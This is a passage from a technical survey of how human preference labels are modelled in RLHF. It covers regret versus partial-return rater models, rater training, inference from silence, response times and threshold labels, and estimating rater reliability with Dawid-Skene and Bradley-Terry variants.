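To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers discarded 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

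Regret predicted the labels better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.573 against 0.620. Random guessing would give 0.693. These losses are equivalent to assigning the observed label a probability of about 56, 54 and 50 per cent respectively, so neither model predicted the labels closely. Part of the loss was unavoidable because participants could call two clips equal, and any model's loss on a tie is at least 0.693.

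A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start of the clip, the rewards in it and the end, achieved 0.548. With the weight on rewards set to 1, the end had a weight of 0.94 and the start −0.53. Under the regret model these weights would be 1 and −1, and under the partial return model both would be 0. People therefore seem to have cared about where the van ended up almost as much as the regret model predicts, but only about half as much about where it started. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models make different predictions, so the difference in accuracy might be smaller for ordinary clips.

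Each of the van's moves had only one possible result, so regret depended only on the rewards in the clip and the change in the most reward the van could still earn. The labels show that people looked ahead, but not whether they would disregard good or bad luck when judging decisions.

The researchers also used each model to infer rewards from the labels and computed the best driving under those rewards. They counted driving as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often.

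Partial return needed extra data to do well. With only the first batch of labels, it always produced driving worse than random, while regret always produced near-optimal driving. The researchers then collected more labels, including some for pairs in which one clip ended sooner than the other. Labels for these pairs show whether an extra move is good or bad, which determines a constant in the reward that can't be determined from equal-length clips.

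Regret had a smaller advantage with simulated raters. When these raters followed the same model that the learner assumed, 30 labels led to near-optimal driving in 83 of 100 random grids for regret and 73 for partial return. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. Regret also takes more computation because the learner has to estimate the best available return for each reward function it considers. The researchers' approximation worked for a small game with six reward features, and they leave more complex tasks to later work.

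### Reading one kind of label as the other

Systems that assume partial return have often worked well, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). A learner that assumes partial return fits a score to each step so that the sums account for the labels. If the rater compares regret, these scores are the steps' regrets with the signs reversed, known as the optimal advantage. In the corridor, every step towards the customer scores 0, the step back to the coin scores −1, and the next step away scores −2.

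A robot that maximises these scores still goes to the customer. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so only the best actions achieve the highest total. When actions have deterministic results, the scores equal the true rewards plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential, which doesn't change which actions are best. The scores can also speed up training because the robot learns immediately whether each step was right. In 100 random grids, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from them than from the true rewards.

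The learned scores can still contain errors, such as a constant added to every step's score. If the constant is 1.5, a step towards the customer scores 1.5 and an ordinary step back scores −0.5. The robot can gain a point with every round trip, so it walks back and forth forever without delivering anything.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared a system that maximised the total of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that adding a constant to every score cannot change. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better from whether the agent could gain points by going round in a loop. If it could, the first system never finished the task, which was a mistake unless the best behaviour was to continue forever. If every loop lost points,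 the first system always finished, even when it should have continued.

Extending the clips past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each extra step, reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers warn against concluding that it is safe to rely on partial return.

Even without errors, the scores reflect which decisions are good in one environment rather than what the rater values. Suppose someone opens a door that leads straight to the customer from the square two steps behind the robot. Going back past the coin and through the door would earn 8 points, while the old route would earn 7. But the learner has given the two steps back scores of −1 and −2, and arriving at the customer a score of 0. If it also gives 0 for arriving through the new door, the robot keeps to the old route.

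The opposite mistake can mislead the learner in the original corridor. Suppose the rater compares partial return and picks clip Y 73 per cent of the time, while the learner assumes the rater compares regret. If the penalty for a step and the reward for a delivery are already known, the learner can fit the labels only by valuing the coin at 5 points. It then sends the robot back for the coin, a detour that loses 2 points and gains 1.

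Developers usually train a language-model chatbot to maximise the score of each answer separately, although the conversation may continue. Under the partial return interpretation, a clarifying question's score would leave out the better answer that the question makes possible later. Under the regret interpretation, the score would already include that benefit, so picking the highest-scoring answer would be right for the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues favour the regret interpretation because it makes sense of what developers do. But both interpretations use the same labels and calculations, so successful training does not show which one is correct.

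### Training raters to fit the model

Developers could also try to get raters to follow the formula the learner assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with the delivery game. The table gives the percentage of labels that match what someone following each model without error would have chosen.

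| Intervention | Target model | People in the treated group | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | Partial return | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the quantity on screen | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train raters | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train raters | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train raters, then switch games | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
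| Train raters, then switch games | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Developers could not show raters the partial return or regret of each clip in practice, because doing so requires knowing the true rewards. Training taught raters to calculate partial return or regret and gave them feedback on practice pairs. The mildest intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or decision-making.

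Every increase in the table was statistically significant, and neither of the small decreases was. However, the tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treated each label as independent even though each person in the smaller experiments supplied up to 50. Exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from both the untrained group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

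Without any intervention, people's labels matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments. This supports the earlier study and leaves less room for regret training to have an effect. Fatigue may also explain why regret training did not carry over to the new game, since participants who received it found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that good decisions could be separated from good luck. The researchers compared regret with a model that counts the rewards in a clip and the change in the van's prospects, including any change due to luck. Untrained raters' labels matched this second model 67.8 per cent of the time and regret 65.9 per cent of the time. The group had only ten people, so this difference is little evidence either way. When raters were asked which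 path reflected better decision-making, the match with regret was 61.2 per cent, which was not significantly lower.

Closer agreement with a model did not always lead to better rewards. Raters trained on partial return followed it much more closely, but a learner that assumed partial return did comparatively poorly with their labels. Few of the randomly generated clips ended early, so the labels again did not determine the constant. Adding 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one clip reached the destination early improved the results. The choice of which clips to compare therefore still matters when raters have been trained to follow the model.

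### Whether training preserves what raters value

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their values into labels without changing the values. Their experiments could not test whether training leaves people's own values intact, because the values were dollar amounts that all participants had been taught. The researchers also excluded participants who had not understood the game well enough.

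Participants who had learned the partial-return rule did not fully accept it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they gave an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The equivalent average for regret was 6.3. A rater who thinks the robot in clip X behaved better can still correctly report that clip Y has the higher score, and a learner designed for the rule can use that report to infer the right rewards. The labels become misleading if the rater follows the rule on some questions and their own judgement on others. Even after training, about a quarter of the group's labels departed from partial return.

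The rule is also easier to apply in a game than elsewhere. The researchers asked the trained raters which path had the highest score so far, which anyone can calculate. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice has no points to add up. The trainer would have to explain how much accuracy, kindness and brevity count, so the labels would partly reflect the trainer's values. Regret training raises a further difficulty, since raters must judge what the best behaviour could have achieved, and their judgement depends on what they believe the agent can do.

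A better test would use something people already care about. Before and after training, researchers could record what participants choose for themselves when they have to live with the result. If those choices stayed the same while the labels moved closer to the rule, the training would probably have changed only the labelling policy. This test would still assume that people's own choices reflect their values, but researchers could examine that assumption separately from the rule they had taught.

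## Learning the labelling policy with extra evidence

A learner can try to infer how raters already turn values into labels, instead of training them to follow a formula. Labels alone cannot reveal this because, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any reward function can explain any labels. Researchers have therefore added evidence from a trainer's silences, tasks whose rewards are already known, ratings of single answers, and the time a rater takes to choose. Each helps only with a further assumption about raters, and results with real people are more limited than those from simulations.

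### When silence means something

A dog trainer who only gives treats will do nothing when the dog makes a mistake, while one who only scolds will do nothing when the dog gets it right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built a learner that allows for this difference. Earlier systems turned reward and punishment into numbers and either ignored a lack of feedback or counted it as zero.

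In their model, a trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. If she thinks the move was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a right move, and
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong move.

The learner starts by treating every action as equally likely to be right. After each move, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of getting the observed feedback if that action were right, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, it runs up, and the trainer does nothing. With ε = 0.05, what the learner infers from the lack of response depends on the trainer's strategy.

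| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right move | Silence after a wrong move | Probability that "up" was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 67% |

A reward means the same from all three trainers, since each is 19 times as likely to give one after a right move as after a wrong one. A learner that doesn't know the strategy can use this. Rewards and punishments tell it which moves are right in some situations, and it can then check whether silence in those situations tends to follow right moves or wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm does this by averaging over all values of μ₊ and μ₋. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

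a × (rewards − punishments) + b × silences,

where a is positive and b is positive if silence seems to mean "right" and negative if it seems to mean "wrong".

They tested both algorithms with volunteers, who trained the dog to chase away rats that appeared at twelve points around a field. The learner in the first trial assumed that trainers respond to everything, so it learned nothing from silence. It still mastered the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 and 19 per cent for two learners that treated feedback as numbers, so its advantage must have come from how it interpreted rewards and punishments. In the second trial, a learner that inferred the trainer's strategy mastered the task in 50 per cent of sessions, while the one that assumed a response to everything did so in 23 per cent. Only 26 people finished training a learner in that trial, and nearly all had some experience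 of training dogs.

That experience affects how people train. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 sessions from the two trials. Trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of them, responded to both right and wrong moves in 93, mostly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who trained the same dog responded to both kinds of move in 151 of 178 sessions, so a learner would gain less from inferring the workers' strategies.

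Assuming the wrong strategy can slow learning or prevent it. In a larger simulated task with a trainer who mostly rewarded, a learner given her strategy took 65 steps to identify the right behaviour, and one that inferred it took 69. A learner that assumed she would respond to everything took 153. One that assumed she mostly punished treated her silence as approval, and in most runs it never found the right behaviour.

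The method relies on trainers judging moves correctly more often than not. If there are only two possible actions, a trainer who wants the first and has an error rate of ε = 0.05 gives exactly the same feedback as one who wants the second and has ε = 0.95. Fixing ε below one half rules out the second trainer. Loftin and colleagues could check this assumption because they had told the trainers what to teach, and they estimated an error rate of 8.5 per cent among the volunteers. Errors must also be random, because if a trainer makes the same mistake every time, the learner will treat it as what she wants.

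*Learning Something from Nothing*, a companion paper, adds the condition that the trainer use a consistent strategy. In about 15 per cent of sessions in the first trial, trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of the session. Several of the same researchers later studied feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017).

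### Learning how a person plans

Loftin and colleagues' learner only had to estimate two numbers for each trainer. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn a person's entire planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. In their example, a student allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but a learner that assumed she cares too much about the short term might conclude that she enjoys writing at night.

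The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns the probability of each action. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

Both versions of the method assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They differ in what else the learner has:

- **Some known rewards.** The learner sees 8,000 demonstrations and knows the rewards behind 7,000 of them. It trains the network on those, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards behind the other 1,000.
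- **A nearly optimal demonstrator.** The learner knows none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

Starting from optimal behaviour steers the network away from the reversed planner, but no theorem guarantees that this works. Shah and colleagues claim only that the impossibility result does not obviously rule out their methods.

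The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally. Two overvalued immediate rewards; the naive one gave in to temptations it had not foreseen, while the sophisticated one took detours to avoid temptation. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended and the other was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which was more likely to choose better actions but did not always do so. The table gives the reward a system would earn by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

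| Planner the learner uses | Average of all 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy agent with no other bias | Noisy naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network that imitates noisy behaviour | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned, from an optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
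| Learned, from no particular start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation of optimal plans | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Among the networks, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that assumed one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. For the optimal agent, the exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 87 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for all five biased agents without noise, even though its assumption about them was wrong. With noisy agents it often failed badly, and its average is well below those of the learned planners. The table of results does not include an exact calculation that allowed for noise, which would have made the comparison fairer.

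Without the optimal start, the learned planner earned 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve agents. The identical figures suggest that the network had learned to ignore the rewards, like the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Yet when the researchers moved the walls of the grid, this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the optimal start. The exact calculation recovered the rewards best but predicted only 26 per cent of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. A developer who chose the planner that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's values.

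Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple simulated problems, with no real people. They also call it a very strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas. For raters, the tasks with known rewards would be questions where developers already know which answer the rater values more, such as factual questions with a payment for accuracy. A rater who is careful on those questions might still judge essays by their length.

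Later findings by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, and by Skalse and Abate, about small errors in a model of the person also apply to learned planners. But the loss from using a network may be less of a problem now. Shah and colleagues used a 2016 network design and expected better designs to improve their results. Also, a rater who compares two finished answers does not have to plan a route.

### Two thresholds for each answer

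If raters split evenly between two answers, an ordinary reward model gives both the same score, whether the raters saw little difference or disagreed strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* considers a model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s. Each time someone judges the answer, its reward is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The probability of picking A over B is then

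P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If every mean and every spread doubles, the top and the bottom of the fraction both double and the probability stays the same. The same is true for any positive multiplier c:

(c·r_A − c·r_B) / √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²) = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²).

Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the comparisons unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale or zero point of the rewards, however many are collected.

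The proposed remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The model treats these as fixed thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ on the reward scale, with τ₁ below τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the answer clears each threshold. Under the normal distribution,

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, which gives

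s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer is acceptable 84 per cent of the time and good 50 per cent of the time, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. If another answer is also good 50 per cent of the time but acceptable only 69 per cent, z₁ is about 0.5, so its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. Raters who compared the two would split evenly. Doubling all the means and spreads would not change the comparisons, but it would change the threshold labels, because the first answer would be good 69 per cent of the time instead of 50.

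The ambiguity that the paper proves matters less than it may appear to. Comparisons already determine which of two answers has the higher mean, because an answer wins more than half of them exactly when its mean is higher. Doubling everything also doubles r − s, so a cautious rule that scores answers by r − s still ranks them the same way. The scale matters for training with a KL penalty, but changing the penalty's weight corrects for it. Thresholds are more useful for deciding whether the best available answer is good enough to give.

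A more serious ambiguity arises because raters compare only answers to the same question. The formula then allows the multiplier to differ between questions, and no single penalty weight can correct for that. If each question has only two answers, the learner must estimate two means and two spreads from one frequency. Threshold labels would also resolve this ambiguity if raters applied the same standard to every question.

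Threshold labels improved reward models in the paper's experiments. One benchmark was RewardBench, where a model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. Adding threshold labels to a model with means and spreads raised its accuracy there from 73.2 to 80.4 per cent when it was trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labelled each comparison, and from 78.7 to 83.8 per cent when it was trained on HelpSteer3. The gains on a second benchmark, PPE-P, were only 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points.

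Fixing the scale cannot explain these gains, because multiplying every mean by the same positive number never changes which answer scores higher. The threshold labels must have improved training in some other way. Preference datasets rarely include ratings of single answers, so the researchers took scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at chosen points in the distribution of scores. The figures above are for labels from one of the DeepSeek judges, and the improved models may have learned some of that judge's opinions about quality. The models that did worse in the main comparison had no access to those opinions, so the experiment does not show whether the gains came from the opinions or from something else about the threshold labels.

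The proof requires the same varying human judgement to produce both the comparisons and the threshold labels. In the experiments, people made the comparisons, but each answer's two threshold labels came from a single machine score. The fitted spread therefore partly reflects how hard it is to predict that score from the text, which may not match how much people's judgements vary.

In a simulation where both kinds of label came from the same source, the method recovered the means and spreads. When the researchers corrupted 40 per cent of the threshold labels, it still beat the model that used none. People could supply threshold labels too, but these labels would not separate values from habits, because a rater who habitually picks long answers will probably also call them good.

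### What a fast choice reveals

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence tends to reach a boundary faster when the difference in value is large. Recording response times along with labels could therefore show how strongly a rater preferred the chosen answer.

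Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about how errors are distributed, which choice frequencies alone cannot do. Suppose a rater's impression of the gap in value between two answers varies from one occasion to the next, and the gap in what they actually value is the average of those impressions. The two raters below both pick A 60 per cent of the time. They take two seconds to choose when the gap seems to be 3 points and five seconds when it seems to be 1.

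| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On 60% of occasions | A seems better by 3 | A seems better by 1 |
| On 40% of occasions | B seems better by 1 | B seems better by 3 |
| Average advantage of A | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Picks A within three seconds | 60% | 0% |
| Picks B within three seconds | 0% | 40% |

A learner that fitted the Bradley-Terry model would infer the same mild preference for A from both raters, and would be wrong about the second.

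The theorem's condition is a weakened form of first-order stochastic dominance. If, for every time limit, the person picks A within the limit at least as often as they pick B within it, then A is at least as good as B on average. A choice within a given time means that the gap between A and B seemed at least a certain size, d. So under the condition, A seems better by d or more at least as often as B does, for every d. A's average advantage is the first of these frequencies minus the second, added up over all values of d, so it cannot be negative.

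Rater 1 satisfies the condition and Rater 2 fails it at three seconds. Rater 2 doesn't satisfy the opposite condition either, because with no time limit they pick A more often. The learner therefore can't tell from Rater 2's choices which answer is better, but it avoids drawing the wrong conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard economic models of noisy choice and standard drift-diffusion models always produce data that satisfy the condition. If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared with each other.

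Instead of making an assumption about errors, the theorem assumes that raters choose faster whenever the gap in value seems larger. Raters can violate this assumption. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, the researchers thought that raters picked copied summaries because doing so was quick. A learner that used response times would treat those quick choices as strong preferences and become more confident in the mistake. It would also misread someone who clicks at random to finish early.

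The theorem also requires enough repeated choices between the same two options to show how response times are distributed, but developers usually collect only a few labels for each pair. *ResponseRank* can use single response times. It sorts comparisons into groups within which speed should mean the same thing, such as comparisons by one rater, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. A rater who is slow at everything therefore does not appear to have weak preferences. The method assumes only that a faster choice within a group indicates a larger gap, and it ignores how many seconds faster the choice was.

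The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. For each comparison it predicts a gap, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The method adds an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom of every ranking. It calculates the probability of a ranking one place at a time, giving each remaining item a chance proportional to exp(gap). With a single comparison and a gap of Δ, this gives

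exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With two comparisons, the ranking has a probability of 49 per cent if the model predicts a gap of 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower, and 22 per cent if it predicts the reverse. Training therefore favours larger gaps for faster choices, while the item at zero favours positive gaps for both.

With simulated raters whose speeds differed, *ResponseRank* matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. This held whether the simulated choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model or a simpler formula. Scrambling the response times removed much of the benefit, which confirmed that the times carried useful information.

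Reward models trained with the real response times recorded in MultiPref performed poorly. The times were grouped by rater and by length of text, because longer answers take longer to read. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking comparisons by how far the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points, so the method can work with real labels when the measure of preference strength is good enough. The recorded times may have been a bad measure because raters also had to state the strength of each preference, judge the answers on several qualities and justify their choices. A dataset that timed only the choice would be a better test.

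## Many raters of unknown reliability or differing values

Preference datasets usually come from many raters, and how they agree and disagree provides evidence that one rater's labels cannot. If all the raters are judging the same thing and make their mistakes independently, a learner can work out how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. However, the labels would look the same if every right answer were reversed and the raters who seem accurate were usually wrong, so the learner cannot tell these two cases apart from the labels alone. If the raters value different things, a learner using this method will treat a minority's values as mistakes.

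### Accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to estimate doctors' error rates from their assessments of the same patients, without knowing which assessments were right. For example, suppose that three raters answer many yes/no questions, and that yes is the right answer half the time. The raters are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. Their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

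Each rater has a skill score c, the share of questions they get right minus the share they get wrong. The three raters score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The learner cannot observe these scores, but it can measure how often two raters agree. Raters 1 and 2 are both right on 72 per cent of questions and both wrong on 2 per cent, so they agree on 74 per cent and disagree on 26 per cent. The difference, 0.48, is their agreement score, and it equals the product of their skill scores, 0.8 × 0.6. The same is true of the other pairs.

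| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Agreement score | Product of skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 26% | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

Multiplying the first two agreement scores and dividing by the third cancels the skills of raters 2 and 3:

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / c₂c₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Two raters would not be enough, because their single agreement score of 0.48 also fits a perfect rater paired with one whose skill is 0.48. Adding a third rater who guesses doesn't help either, because that rater's agreement score with each of the other two is zero.

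The square does not determine the sign of c₁. If c₁ is 0.8, the accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 per cent. If it is −0.8, they are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and the right answer to every question is reversed. Both cases produce exactly the same labels. The usual way to choose between them is to assume that most raters beat chance, although knowing this about one rater would be enough. Knowing that yes is right 80 per cent of the time would also determine the sign, because accurate raters would then say yes more often than no. This does not help when raters compare two answers shown in random order, since each position then holds the better answer half the time.

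Later theorems extend the result to more than two labels and to raters whose accuracy depends on the right answer. Outside exceptional cases, three independent raters are still enough, up to a renaming of the answers.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels. Raters can choose either answer or call a tie, and the method assumes that every comparison has a true preference. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label given each true preference. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true preferences from the tables and the tables from the estimated preferences. It then trains the language model with less weight on comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. Among equally reliable raters, a three-to-two vote has a consistency of 0.03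 and a unanimous vote has a consistency of 1. At one setting, these become weights of 0.51 and 0.88.

Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary and say it is not meant to force one objectively correct answer. But the reliability scores measure agreement with that summary, so a rater who regularly disagrees with the others gets a low score, whether they are careless or value different things in an answer.

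### When raters share an error

The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose rater 1 is careful and right 90 per cent of the time, while raters 2 and 3 always pick the longer answer, which happens to be the better one 70 per cent of the time. Their skill scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Rater 1 has an agreement score of 0.32 with each of the others, but raters 2 and 3 agree on everything and score 1. The learner computes

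c₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024,

so c₁ is 0.32 and the careful rater appears to be right only 66 per cent of the time. The same formula gives each of the other two a skill of 1. The learner concludes that the raters who follow length are perfect, and it takes length for quality.

Three raters give three agreement scores and three unknown skills, so the scores can't reveal the error, but adding a fourth rater can. If the fourth is another careful rater, also right 90 per cent of the time and independent of the first, the careful pair has an agreement score of 0.64, the length pair has 1, and every mixed pair has 0.32. If all four made independent mistakes, the learner could split them into two pairs in any way and the product of the two agreement scores would be the same. Here one split gives 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 and the other two give 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10, so some of the raters must share an influence.

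The mismatch doesn't show which raters are unreliable. The careful pair may be tracking quality while the other two share a shortcut, or length may be what matters and the careful pair may share an irrelevant taste that makes them agree with each other too often. Both explanations fit all the labels. If every rater uses the same shortcut, no mismatch appears at all. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, raters generally favoured copied text and the researchers did not. A learner that judged everyone by agreement would have rated the researchers as unreliable if the raters outnumbered them.

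A learner can correct for an influence that raters share if someone has identified it in advance. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does this, FactorBT, which Bugakova and co-authors proposed in 2019. FactorBT assumes each choice depends partly on the items' rewards and partly on features known to be irrelevant, such as an item's position on the screen. Position is clearly irrelevant if the experimenter randomized it, but treating length as irrelevant is a claim about what raters value, which the labels can't support.

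### Reliability in comparisons

Pooling raters of different reliability can break the Bradley-Terry model even if each rater follows it. Suppose half the raters value A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 with β = 1, and the other half click at random. Together they pick A over B 69 per cent of the time, B over C 69 per cent and A over C 74 per cent. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two frequencies would imply 83 per cent for the third. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use the term "annotator misspecification" for a mismatch between how raters are assumed to choose and how they actually choose. They found that it can produce badly tuned models and suggest that this could make it hard to learn from raters with diverse viewpoints.

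Crowd-BT, a model that Chen and co-authors published in 2013, gives each rater s a reliability β_s between 0 and 1. Write σ for the logistic function. The rater picks item i over item j with probability

β_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − β_s) σ(r_j − r_i),

which means that they follow the true rewards with probability β_s and the reversed rewards otherwise. At β_s = ½ they choose at random.

Shejole and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model instead, with a separate β for each rater. Rater s picks item w over item l with probability

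σ(β_s(r_w − r_l)),

where β_s lies between −1, for what they call an adversarial rater, and 1. The two models differ most on easy questions. With a gap of 10 between the rewards, a Crowd-BT rater with β = 0.9 still picks the worse item 10 per cent of the time, while a Boltzmann rater with β = 0.5 does so less than 1 per cent of the time. Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes press the wrong button, and the Boltzmann model suits people whose judgement is blurred.

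Their algorithm, BoRaEM, estimates the rewards and the reliabilities together by alternating between them:

- With the reliabilities fixed, it finds the rewards that best explain the labels. Raters with β near 0 have little influence, and the labels of raters with negative β count in reverse.
- With the rewards fixed, it estimates each rater's β from how often, and by how much, the items they chose have the higher reward.

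The logistic curve has no simple formula for either step. BoRaEM replaces it with a quadratic curve that touches it at the current estimate, and then each step has an exact solution. If d is the reward of the item that the rater chose minus the reward of the other one, the new reliability is

β_s = Σd / (2Σκd²), where κ = tanh(β_s d / 2) / (2β_s d),

with the old β_s used in κ and both sums taken over that rater's comparisons. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs whose rewards all differ by 2, and picks the better item in eight. The top of the fraction is 16 − 4 = 12. Repeating the calculation brings β to 0.69, at which the model predicts exactly 80 per cent correct. A rater who picked the better item in only two pairs would end at −0.69. In practice the algorithm also pulls every β towards zero, which would reduce 0.69 to 0.60 here and matters less for raters with many labels.

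Shejole and colleagues tested it on two sets of comparisons with a known correct order. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two photographed faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs a method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
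|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.575 | 0.341 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.579 | 0.378 |
| BoRaEM | 0.580 | 0.370 |

The gain on faces is equivalent to putting only an extra 0.2 per cent of pairs in the right order. The people who built that dataset had already removed workers who failed questions with large age gaps, so there was less unreliability to model. The gain on the reading passages is larger, but Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM there. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was speed, since it took 7 seconds on the faces and Crowd-BT took 138.

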